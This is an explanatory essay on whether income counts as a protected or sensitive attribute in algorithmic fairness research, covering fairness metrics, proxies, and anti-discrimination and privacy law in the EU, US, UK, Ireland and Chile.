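# Protected and sensitive attributes in fairness research: which features count, and whether income is one of them

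## What protected and sensitive mean, and how income enters a fairness test

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies whether decision systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Researchers usually sort the people a system has evaluated into groups, then compare how often members of each group got a loan, a job or release from custody, and how often the system was wrong about them. Researchers must first choose which feature to sort people by, and they disagree about which features qualify.

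A bank might use a model to approve or refuse mortgage applications based on each applicant's salary, savings, debts, employment history and postal code. An auditor could compare the model's decisions for women and men, or for applicants of different ethnic origins, because many countries forbid lenders to discriminate on those grounds. The auditor could also compare people who care for a sick relative with people who do not, or applicants on low incomes with applicants on high ones. Income is awkward to test because it affects whether a borrower can keep up the payments, so we would expect a credit model to refuse poor applicants more often than rich ones. But people on low incomes can also be refused for reasons other than their ability to repay, and an auditor who never compares income groups will not find those refusals.

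### Protected, sensitive, demographic, social

Papers use "demographic," "protected," "sensitive" and "social" for the feature that defines the groups, often interchangeably. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, distinguishes them. "Demographic" is the broadest. It comes from the study of populations, and marketers also apply it to hobbies and number of children. "Protected" comes from law, so what it covers varies by country and by domain, such as housing or hiring. "Sensitive" can refer to private data. "Social" tends to mean socially constructed attributes such as race and gender, and does not always include age. Wang classes genetic information, for example, as sensitive and protected but not as demographic or social. Wang accepts loose usage in work on methods that apply to any group, but the distinctions matter when a paper makes a claim about law or privacy.

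Much of the literature, however, uses the two terms loosely. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a broad survey, Caton and Haas (2020) treat "protected" and "sensitive" as synonyms and add that a protected variable can be any feature that concerns people. Under that definition, income qualifies. *Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024) gives education level as an example of a protected attribute, alongside race, age and gender, although the EU's equality directives do not cover it. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) also merges the terms, but it limits "sensitive attribute data" to membership of the classes that US civil rights laws protect, which excludes income unless a statute names it. Two papers can therefore both report a test "across sensitive attributes" but cover quite different attributes.

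Some researchers distinguish between the two terms. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (2023), a study of lending, starts from the characteristics that fair lending laws protect and adds others "that may be seen as sensitive". One of these is being a carer, which is identified from carer benefit payments and applies to 2.5% of the applicants. This usage fits these definitions. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which a particular law forbids discrimination in a particular domain. A *sensitive attribute* is the attribute across which a fairness study compares outcomes, whether or not any law protects it. By these definitions, income is the sensitive attribute in every study that compares income groups, regardless of whether that was the right comparison to make.

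### Risky to disclose, or a ground for unfair treatment

Privacy lawyers use "sensitive" in another sense, for data that can harm a person if the wrong people get it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lists such data as "special categories", and income is not among them. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify someone.

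The two senses share a history. In a 1973 resolution, the Council of Europe advised private data banks against recording details of intimate private life and, in the same sentence, against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination. The two lists still do not match. The EU's non-discrimination directives cover six characteristics, and van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, finds only four of them among the GDPR's special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two are age and gender. An employer in the EU generally may not reject someone for being a woman or for being 58, but neither fact is special category data. Conversely, political opinions, trade union membership and genetic data are special categories that the directives do not protect, according to a Dutch article, *De spanning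 tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025). Income is on neither list.

The GDPR in principle bans the collection of special category data, with exceptions such as explicit consent, so the bank's auditor may have no lawful record of applicants' ethnicity to use in comparing approval rates. Van Bekkum's article is about an exception in the EU's AI Act of 2024 that lets developers collect such data to find and correct bias. The special-category ban does not cover income, and the lender has already asked for it, so income is among the easiest attributes for a lender to audit.

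Legislators have considered adding financial data to their lists of sensitive data, and some have done so. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that the European consumer organisation wanted financial data on the list before the EU adopted the GDPR. The final text left it out. In the United States, an overview of state privacy laws by TeachPrivacy (2026) puts financial account information among the less common categories. Connecticut added it with amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026. WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers account numbers, log-in details and card numbers together with any code or password needed to open the account. It does not cover salary figures, which give no access to an account.

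Chile's new data protection law, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), goes further and lists a person's socioeconomic situation as sensitive personal data, alongside ethnic origin, union membership and health. That seems to include a record of someone's income. The law is not yet in force. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that Chile's Congress approved a delay in November 2026, until October 2027. The law also concerns how data is handled, and nothing in its definition of sensitive data forbids a Chilean bank to refuse a mortgage because the applicant earns too little. So even in Chile, income is sensitive in the privacy sense but not protected in the discrimination sense.

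### The notation and three fairness metrics

A fairness test needs four quantities: the features the model takes in (*X*), the sensitive attribute (*A*), the true outcome (*Y*) and the decision (*D*). In the mortgage case, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant would repay, *D* = 1 means that the bank approves the loan, and *A* is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group. The letters vary from paper to paper. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that *p*, *s* and *a* are all used for the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who gave two of the three metrics below their standard form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write *Ŷ* instead of *D*.

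*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of group 0 whom the bank approves.

*Equal opportunity* requires the same approval rate among those who would repay:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

*Equalised odds* adds the same requirement for those who would default:

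P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

A model can meet some of these fairness criteria and fail another. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay in group 0 and 600 in group 1. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it meets both equalised odds and equal opportunity. But it approves 760 people in group 0 and 620 in group 1, a gap of 14 percentage points, so it fails demographic parity. To close the gap by approving more of group 1, the bank would need 140 extra approvals. Only 60 of the rejected applicants in that group would repay, so at least 80 of the new borrowers would default.

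Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this kind of result. Where repayment rates differ between groups, the metric rules out even a model that predicts every applicant correctly. It also lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Hardt and colleagues' own metrics have a weakness too, because they rely on *Y*. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that a "true" outcome is only one that somebody recorded, and it may not have come about fairly. In lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor can compute demographic parity from the bank's decisions alone, but equal opportunity also requires repayment outcomes, which the auditor would have to assume for refused applicants.

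None of the three formulas restricts what *A* may be. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of attribute, outcome and decision, not on what the attribute means. An auditor can therefore use income as *A* and do the same calculation as for race. Wang is wary of how easy this is, and thinks researchers should give a reason before applying a method used for one attribute to another. Because income is a number, the auditor also has to divide people into groups, for example at the median or a poverty threshold, and the size of the gap may depend on the cutoff.

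### Four roles for income

Income turns up all over the fairness literature, but usually not as the thing that defines the groups. It can play four roles.

| Role of income | Place in the notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | *Y* | A model predicts who earns above a threshold, and a researcher compares its errors for women and men |
| Input | part of *X* | The bank's model uses salary to decide on a mortgage |
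| Explanation of a gap | a feature the auditor holds fixed | An auditor compares women and men who have the same income |
| Sensitive attribute | *A* | An auditor compares applicants on low and high incomes |

The outcome role confuses newcomers most, because one of the field's most popular datasets is called Adult Census Income. Researchers usually use it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they typically compare groups defined by sex or race. Even hundreds of results on "income data" may therefore not show how a system treats the poor. *Software Fairness* (2022), a survey of fairness work on software, found that 79.5% of the works it covered study age, gender or race, and fewer than 2.5% study class. Those counts are from 2022 and cover only one part of the field, but they suggest how rarely income had been treated as a sensitive attribute.

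Researchers usually accept income as a model input without comment. Kilbertus gives salary as the first example of a non-sensitive feature, which is the ordinary view of it in a credit model. Income can also play an explanatory role in an audit, whether or not the model uses it. An auditor who finds that a bank approves fewer women may ask whether the gap persists among women and men with equal incomes. If it doesn't, the bank's decisions satisfy *conditional demographic parity*. Researchers argue most about studies that give income both roles, where a bank's model takes salary as an input and the auditor compares its decisions for women and men within the same salary band.

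### Proxies

Removing a feature from a model does not remove the information it carried if a proxy for it remains. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another attribute because the two are correlated. The standard example is postal code, which can indicate ethnicity in a segregated city. Van Bekkum explains how to test for a proxy with the example of a government office that uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to look for student grant fraud. The office first measures how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It then tries to predict students' ethnicity from all three, since together they may reveal much more than any one does. If the prediction is accurate, the factors are a proxy. The test requires the students' actual ethnicity, so discrimination is harder to find when sensitive data is not collected. Income can be a proxy and can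 also have proxies. Caton and Haas list it among the proxies for gender and marital status, while van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, describe postal code as a frequent proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's economic and social position. A bank that deletes salaries from its data but keeps postal codes therefore still has some information about who is poor.

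### Where researchers draw the line

According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), EU law offers broad principles and some domain-specific rules, but is otherwise ambiguous about which characteristics count as protected or sensitive for a given problem. Researchers have decided this for themselves in different ways.

Some researchers take their list of protected attributes from the law. This doesn't necessarily exclude income, since *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) draws on human rights and anti-discrimination law around the world and includes socioeconomic status among its seven main categories. Others count any attribute on which people may suffer discrimination, so in *MIFair* (2026) the choice depends on the context and the application. A third group considers income a legitimate reason for many decisions, especially in lending, and therefore a poor candidate for a fairness constraint,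 which requires a model's results to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Other researchers would rather not use a list of personal attributes. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) focuses instead on the conditions of a place or an institution, such as the funding of a neighbourhood's schools, because a government can improve them.

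## The view that the law should set the list

The first argument for taking the list from the law is that a legislature has a better claim than a computer scientist to decide which inequalities a bank must justify. Voters can replace legislators who choose the attributes badly, whereas a researcher answers mainly to peer reviewers. A bank that chooses its own attributes can leave out the ones on which it does badly.

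A closed list also lets developers know when their testing is finished. If the law covers age, sex and ethnicity, they can test for those and stop, but they can't do this with a list that includes "anything on which people may suffer discrimination". Businesses ask for this certainty. When the Irish government consulted on a ban on socio-economic discrimination, the business group Chambers Ireland welcomed the idea in its *Request for Submission on Updates to Ireland's Equality Legislation* (2025), but wanted clear definitions of "poverty" and "social status", with practical examples of what would and would not break the law.

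Compliance is also a main reason companies test for gaps between groups. A customer could sue a lender over a gap between women and men. A gap between carers and other applicants may only embarrass the lender, so it may prefer not to look for one.

*Fair Enough?*, a paper largely by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lists open questions for developers, the first of which is which groups to protect in a given case. The paper treats this as a choice for society rather than a technical one. It also describes how US researchers devised statistical measures of fairness for school and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. By the mid-1970s they knew that some of the measures conflicted, and by the end of the decade the work had mostly stopped, probably in part because researchers never agreed on what counted as unfair discrimination. This history only partly supports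 the view that the law should set the list. Congress had already given the researchers a list of protected groups, and many of them worked on race, but they seem to have struggled with how to measure unfairness, which a list of attributes does not settle.

### What six laws cover

US mortgage lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, which together cover race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital and family status, age and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to refuse people because their income comes from public assistance. This protects the source of the income, not the amount, so it doesn't help a low-paid worker who claims no benefits. If two applicants each have $2,000 a month, one from wages and the other from disability benefits, the lender may refuse both because $2,000 is too little for the loan, but may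 not refuse the second just because the money comes from the government.

US employment law does not prohibit discrimination based on income or any other economic characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and later statutes add disability, genetic information and, for workers aged 40 or over, age.

The EU equality directives protect some of their six characteristics in more areas than others. As *Fair Enough?* sets out, the rules on racial and ethnic origin apply to employment, social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services, while the rules on gender apply to employment and to goods and services. The rules on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation apply only to employment. The directives therefore forbid a bank from refusing an applicant a mortgage because of her ethnicity, but an applicant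 refused because of her religion has to rely on national law.

Two European human rights texts have longer lists. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names "property" and "social origin", and its list is open because it bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those listed. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also names property and social origin, and its list ends with "other status". Article 14 applies only together with another Convention right, such as respect for the home.

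The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics. Six correspond to those in the EU directives, and the other three are pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, and marriage and civil partnership. *Fair Enough?* calls the Act a noteworthy exception to the general ambiguity, because one statute lists the characteristics and sets the rules for all of them. Neither income nor class is on the list. In Scotland and Wales, another section of the Act requires some public bodies to consider how to reduce inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage, but it gives individuals no right to sue.

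| Law | Who has to comply | Economic ground |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Income from public assistance |
| US employment statutes | Employers above a minimum size | None |
| EU equality directives | Member states, which must pass laws that bind employers and sellers | None |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Property, social origin |
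| European Convention, Article 14 | The states that have joined the Convention | Property, social origin, other status |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers, landlords and public bodies in Great Britain | None |

Both in Europe and elsewhere, the laws that name property bind governments, while those that bind private companies mostly leave it out. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* compares eight bodies of law. Five of its six human rights texts name property or something close to it: "fortune" in the African Charter, "wealth" in the Arab Charter, "economic status" in the ASEAN declaration. The other two bodies of law apply to firms. EU hiring law has no economic ground, and the only one in US fair lending law is public assistance. Researchers who follow the law can therefore end up with different lists. Those who use human rights charters will include economic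 position, while those who use the laws under which a customer can sue a bank will usually leave it out.

Even where a law names property, the term may not mean income. According to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Policy Statement on Socio-Economic Status as a ground of discrimination* (2024), "property" in the UN's covenant on economic and social rights is a broad concept that includes land and personal possessions, or the lack of them. A well-paid tenant with no savings has a high income but little property, so an auditor would group her differently depending on which one the law means.

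The EU has begun to apply the Charter's grounds to private lenders. *Fair Enough?* quotes a proposed directive on consumer credit that would bar lenders from discriminating on any ground in Article 21 when they set the conditions for getting a loan. The EU adopted the directive in 2023, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers personal loans and credit cards but not mortgages, and lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Article 21 includes property, so property is a protected ground in EU consumer credit, although a lender can presumably still use income to judge whether a borrower will repay.

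### Wealth in the constitutional courts

Lawyers usually trace the way US constitutional law treats poverty to *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for its schools partly through local property taxes, so districts with expensive property could raise more. Parents in Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican American district of San Antonio, sued the state. In the 1967–68 school year, Edgewood had $356 per pupil, while Alamo Heights, a rich district in the same city, had $594.

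The outcome depended on how closely the court would examine the Texas system. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that disadvantage a "suspect class", such as a racial group, or that restrict a fundamental right. Most other laws survive if they are rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court chose this more lenient test by five votes to four, and Texas won. The majority found no definable class of poor people whom the system disadvantaged, because poor families do not all live in districts with little taxable property. It also said that the system left no child without any schooling, and that the Constitution does not make education a fundamental right.

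*Rodriguez* limits only what people can demand from government under the Constitution, so it doesn't support the broader claim that wealth is unprotected in the United States. The ruling never applied to private lenders, and it doesn't stop Congress or a state from passing a statute that protects people on low incomes.

Judges elsewhere have sometimes been more receptive. In *Redmond v. Minister for the Environment* (2001), a case about the deposits that election candidates had to pay, an Irish High Court judge said that a law that discriminates on the basis of money, even unintentionally, is "an attack upon the dignity" of people who have none. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission cites the case as evidence that the constitution offers some protection, but notes that constitutional actions are slow and expensive, which is a particular problem for poor people.

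The European Court of Human Rights leaves governments wide discretion on economic and social policy. In *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), it considered a Dutch policy that set minimum income conditions for people who wanted to move into certain inner-city areas. The court found no violation of the applicant's freedom to choose where to live. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority had not examined the case as one of discrimination. They thought the income conditions stigmatised the poor and might also discriminate indirectly by race and gender, because unemployment hit immigrants and single mothers hardest.

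### Countries that already protect economic status

Several EU countries have gone beyond the directives. A list from a European Commission comparison of national laws, reproduced by the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, shows that Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia protect some form of property, Hungary protects financial status, Slovenia protects economic situation and France protects economic vulnerability. Other countries use vaguer terms such as "social status", which may or may not cover income.

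People use these laws to very different degrees. In Belgium, complaints to the equality body about wealth rose from 76 in 2015 to 184 in 2020, making it the fourth most common ground. Economic vulnerability was the seventh most common in France. Greek complainants rarely invoke social status, and Bulgarian complaints about it rarely succeed. Complaint counts don't measure how much discrimination there is, since they also depend on whether people know their rights, but the Belgian and French figures suggest that people will use an economic ground once they have one. A developer testing a lending model for use in Brussels therefore has a legal reason to look at wealth that a developer in London lacks.

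### The Irish dispute

Ireland's equality laws protect nine grounds, and campaigners have spent more than twenty years asking for a tenth, socio-economic status. Opponents say it's too broad to define. This matters for fairness research because auditors, like legislators, have to decide who belongs to the group.

Irish law already has one narrow economic ground. Landlords may not discriminate against tenants because they receive rent supplement, housing assistance or another welfare payment. Between 2016 and 2020, the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears discrimination complaints, decided 138 cases on this ground, compared with 14 private renting cases on the other nine grounds combined. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission takes this as proof that an economic ground can work in practice. The cases are good evidence for protecting the source of a person's income, because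 a tenant either receives the payment or does not, but weaker evidence for protecting low income, which requires a threshold.

Two bills proposed definitions of the wider ground. The Oireachtas' *Equality (Miscellaneous Provisions) Bill 2017* (2017), from two opposition members of the Irish parliament, required a "socially identifiable status" of disadvantage. This could stem from someone's family background, address, homelessness, poverty, or the level or source of their income. A second bill, in 2021, dropped the level of income but kept poverty and the source of income. It added illiteracy, education, employment status, accent and "any other similar circumstance".

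Legislators first had to decide whether the ground should protect only disadvantaged people. ByrneWallace Shields' *Two private members bills propose prohibition of discrimination* reports that the government objected to the 2017 bill because it thought wealthier people could use it to challenge their exclusion from means-tested benefits. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission would prevent this with an "asymmetric" ground, which only disadvantaged people could invoke. The definition in the 2017 bill already required disadvantage, which seems to weaken the objection.

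US discrimination law mostly protects advantaged and disadvantaged groups alike. Men can sue for sex discrimination and white people for race discrimination, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to do so. But a worker under 40 cannot sue because an employer preferred an older one, and the public assistance clause in lending law protects only people who receive assistance.

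An auditor needs to know whether the legal ground is symmetric or asymmetric. Demographic parity is symmetric, so a model fails it if it approves poor applicants either more or less often than rich ones. Under an asymmetric ground, only a gap that harms the poor could break the law.

The 2021 bill also required disadvantage to be more than temporary, which would presumably exclude people briefly between jobs. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission wants the condition removed because it is unclear how long "temporary" lasts and judges might disagree. The condition would also be hard to build into a fairness test, because a dataset with one year's income cannot distinguish someone who has been poor for a decade from someone who recently lost a job.

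The bill's third condition was membership of a "socially or geographically identifiable group" that suffers from the disadvantage. The wording appears to come from the human rights act of Canada's Northwest Territories. The condition resembles the concern about a definable class in *Rodriguez*, and it would exclude many of the groups that researchers use, since people who earn less than the median may have little else in common. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission opposes this condition too. Many complainants have no lawyer and would struggle to prove membership, and people move in and out of disadvantage. A middle-class professional might receive a housing payment without belonging to any disadvantaged group.

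The commission responds to the general worry about vagueness by saying that people once raised it about age and disability too, and that courts handled both. It also recommends that the law include a list of indicators and that the state do research to choose them. That seems sensible, though the recommendation implies that nobody yet knows which indicators work best.

None of these proposals has become law. The 2017 bill passed a first vote in the Dáil, the lower house, but lapsed when parliament dissolved in January 2020. The Oireachtas' *Equality (Miscellaneous Provisions) Bill 2021* (2023) records a government motion to delay the second bill by 18 months, pending a review of equality law. In May 2025 a bill in the upper house also failed to advance. It would have covered accent, postcode and source of income, according to INOU (2025), an organisation of unemployed people. INOU's *Add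 the 10th Alliance at the Oireachtas* (2025) reports that the government had delayed the bill by 12 months.

Meanwhile, the government published its own draft equality bill in January 2025, without the new ground. A parliamentary committee recommended adding it (Irish Legal News, *Oireachtas committee backs inclusion of socio-economic discrimination in equality bill*) in an October 2025 report (FLAC, 2025). By April 2026 the bill was still at the outline stage and on neither of the government's priority lists (William Fry, *Summer Government Legislation Programme*, 2026). FLAC, a legal rights group, describes the bill's progress as "seemingly stalled" in its 2026 factsheet *Equality & Anti-Discrimination*.

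### Economic position in AI legislation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that pressures people in debt into ruinous loans could fall under it. A credit model that refuses poor applicants would generally not, because it doesn't distort their behaviour. Article 5 is therefore weak support for the claim that EU law protects people from unequal treatment by income.

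The AI Act relies mostly on other laws to define which biases developers must test for. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A cautious developer could read "fundamental rights" as a reference to the Charter and so include property, while one who wanted a shorter list would look only at the directives.

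The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, lists source of income and income level as protected characteristics, along with race, sex, disability and others. It would apply to algorithms that affect important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and healthcare. The bill covers perceived traits as well as actual ones, so it would also apply to a company that guesses someone's income from a postal code instead of asking for it.

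The entry for income level has an exception for "the ability to pay for a specific good or service being offered". This changes little in hiring, because an applicant pays the employer nothing, so a model that marked people down for coming from poor households would still need a justification. The exception may matter a great deal in lending. Suppose someone who earns $28,000 a year asks for a $3,000 loan and can afford the repayments, but the model refuses because people on low incomes default more often. The lender would argue that default rates for her income group measure ability to pay, while the applicant would argue that the exception concerns her own ability to pay for this loan. The bill's definitions do not settle which is right.

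The bill would ban disparate impact as well as direct discrimination. If an algorithm has a worse effect on a protected group, the company must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Even then, the practice is unlawful if an alternative could serve the same interest with a smaller disparity. Companies may test their own systems for discrimination without breaking this rule, which removes one reason to avoid testing.

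As written, "income level" protects rich people as well as poor ones, so the Irish government's old objection is stronger here. An algorithm that decides who gets a means-tested benefit sorts people by income on purpose, and the exception for ability to pay does not obviously cover it, because the recipient isn't buying anything. A court might well accept that helping the poor is a legitimate interest, but a definition that covered only poor people would have avoided the question. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

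### Income rules and the retreat from disparate impact

Even a law that doesn't protect income can restrict how a company uses it. An income threshold is a neutral rule, but it may exclude more women than men or more Black applicants than white ones. Under the disparate impact standard, the company then has to justify the threshold. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which is what the dissenting judges in *Garib* had in mind. Supporters of the legal view can therefore answer the charge that they ignore poverty by saying that a test by sex or race may reveal when an income rule does unjustified harm to a protected group.

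US federal agencies have been moving away from this standard. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing it. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order did not change the statutes, so workers and mortgage applicants can still sue under them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

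These changes left the list of protected attributes the same but altered the chance that a federal agency would pursue a bank whose income threshold disproportionately excludes Black applicants. If a firm tests mainly to comply with the law, it has less reason to measure the racial gap when it expects less enforcement. Disparate impact law never helped poor people harmed by such a threshold if they were not disproportionately members of any protected group.

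### Which law, and for what decision

Which attributes are legally protected depends on the place and the setting. Age is protected in lending in the United States, but the EU equality directives cover it only at work. People in Northern Ireland have no protection from age discrimination when they buy goods or use services, although people in Great Britain and the Republic of Ireland do (Barr and Connolly, *Age Discrimination (Goods, Facilities and Services) Bill Paper*, 2026). A member of the Northern Ireland Assembly introduced a bill in June 2026 to close this gap. Legislators also add grounds for a single industry. William Fry lists an Irish bill that would forbid financial companies to discriminate against cancer survivors.

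Laws differ between countries, but I think a company that tests one product for one market can still take its list from the law. A bank that offers mortgages in Manchester knows that the Equality Act applies, and its lawyers can name the nine protected characteristics. Different laws elsewhere are no more of a problem for the bank than different tax codes.

Letting the law set the list works less well for research. A paper that tests a new method on a public dataset has no place of deployment, and companies sell general-purpose AI models in dozens of countries with different lists. Knowing the jurisdiction also does not help much where the list is open. The European Court of Human Rights has held that place of residence can count as "other status" under Article 14, although the article does not mention residence. Researchers can partly solve this by naming the law and the type of decision.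 For example, they can write "attributes protected under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act" instead of "protected attributes", so that readers know what a study covered.

The Irish history is also a problem for the argument from authority, which assumes that a ground is missing because a legislature decided to leave it out. INOU blames the delays on a reluctance to change the practices of the state and some businesses. A defender of the legal view could answer that the definition is hard to write, as the disagreements over temporary disadvantage and identifiable groups show. But postponing a ground is different from rejecting it, and the Dáil voted in favour of the 2017 bill.

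## The view that any attribute with potential for discrimination should count

Researchers who look beyond the law are concerned about delays in legal protection. Legislators usually protect a group only after its members have organised and complained about mistreatment. Ireland has not yet banned socio-economic discrimination, so an employer there can lawfully reject someone because of the estate they live on, and an auditor who takes the list of attributes from Irish law has no reason to check for this. The US Congress banned race and sex discrimination at work in 1964, but it did not protect older workers until 1967, or disabled people in most private jobs until 1990. An auditor who copied the statute in 1966 would have left out age, even though employers were already turning older applicants away. Each country's list also reflects its own history. Wang points out that Indian law covers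 caste and South African law covers HIV status.

In France, museum guards made a poor family leave because they thought the family's smell might disturb other visitors. The debate that followed led parliament to ban discrimination based on economic vulnerability in 2016. De Schutter (2022), writing as the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, tells the story in *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage* as part of a case for similar bans everywhere.

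If the guards were wrong to expel the family, expelling them would be equally wrong under the old law and the new one. On this view, fairness researchers should test any attribute that may expose people to unfair treatment, whether or not the law protects it yet. Income then counts if poor people face the kind of treatment that protected groups face.

### The evidence on "povertyism"

De Schutter calls negative attitudes and behaviour towards people in poverty "povertyism". It includes the beliefs that they are lazy and cannot keep commitments. De Schutter considers it to be as pervasive, toxic and harmful as racism and sexism.

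The report cites a French test in which researchers sent employers CVs, some of which contained signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary housing shelter or a previous job in a social enterprise. The net discrimination rate against these candidates was 30%. (This rate is usually the share of cases in which only the ordinary candidate got a positive answer, minus the share in which only the poor one did.) In a Canadian survey, only 39% of people had at least "somewhat positive" feelings towards people on social assistance, the lowest figure for any group. In the Netherlands, teachers recommended lower levels of secondary school to low-income pupils than to pupils from richer families, relative to the pupils' test results.

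The Dutch finding is the closest of the three to a fairness test. It resembles conditional demographic parity, with the test result held fixed, and is the only one that compares people by income. The French CVs signalled deep poverty, whereas a low-paid cleaner with a steady job and a rented flat would have sent a CV more like the ordinary one. The Canadian survey was about people on benefits. Some of De Schutter's other evidence concerns caste, such as an Indian experiment in which low-caste pupils did worse at solving mazes when the experimenters made their caste public. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, cite psychological studies that found the same effect for social class. Together, these findings are good evidence that people treat the visibly poor badly, but weaker evidence about people who simply earn little.

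De Schutter also explains how discrimination can outlast the prejudice behind it. An employer may begin with a false belief about poor applicants and later use poverty as a shortcut, because checking each person takes effort. Employers may also assume that others have already assessed a long-term unemployed applicant and found a reason to reject them. A hiring model trained on these decisions could learn the same shortcut without anyone intending it.

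Tests by race and sex can miss differences in how people with low incomes are treated. De Schutter distinguishes "horizontal" inequalities, between groups such as women and men, from "vertical" ones, between people higher and lower in the income distribution. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men, and half of each group has a low income. The bank approves 100 of the 500 low-income women and 400 of the 500 other women, and it approves the same numbers of men. Both sexes have an approval rate of 50%, so the bank satisfies demographic parity by sex. Yet it approves 20% of low-income applicants and 80% of the rest. Some of that gap may reflect ability to repay, but an auditor who compares only women and men won't find the gap.

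### Which attributes qualify

"Potential for discrimination" needs some limit. An employer could discriminate against people whose first names have three syllables, and an auditor could test for it, but hardly anyone thinks auditors should. Philosophers and legal theorists have proposed several criteria for distinguishing race and religion from attributes like name length, and low income fits some of these criteria well and others poorly.

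The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* treats *social salience* as part of the standard account. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Groups defined by sex, race or religion meet this definition, unlike people with green eyes. The definition comes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) still defines group discrimination by socially salient groups.

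People can't see a salary, so they react to clothes, accents and addresses. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen retell how the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, wearing a scruffy leather jacket, visited a doctor in a working-class part of town. The doctor was brusque until Wolff mentioned being a university professor, and then took another look at the file. An auditor with salary records would have classed Wolff as high-income and counted the visit as bad treatment of a well-paid patient.

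Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen argue for protecting socioeconomic class, which includes social ties, tastes and family background as well as money. Visible poverty and class are salient, but earning less than the median mostly isn't. Lenders and landlords do ask for people's income, so it is noticeable in a few important settings, though perhaps not in enough of them to meet the definition of salience.

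Khaitan argues in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) that the law's purpose is to remove "abiding, pervasive, and substantial" disadvantage of one group relative to another. Low income seems to fit this almost by definition. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen think Khaitan's reasoning applies even better to the poor than to groups the law already protects, because lack of money tends to come with worse health, lower standing and less self-respect. But "abiding" raises the same difficulty as the Irish bill's condition about temporary disadvantage, because a medical student and a family that has been poor for three generations may report the same income this year.

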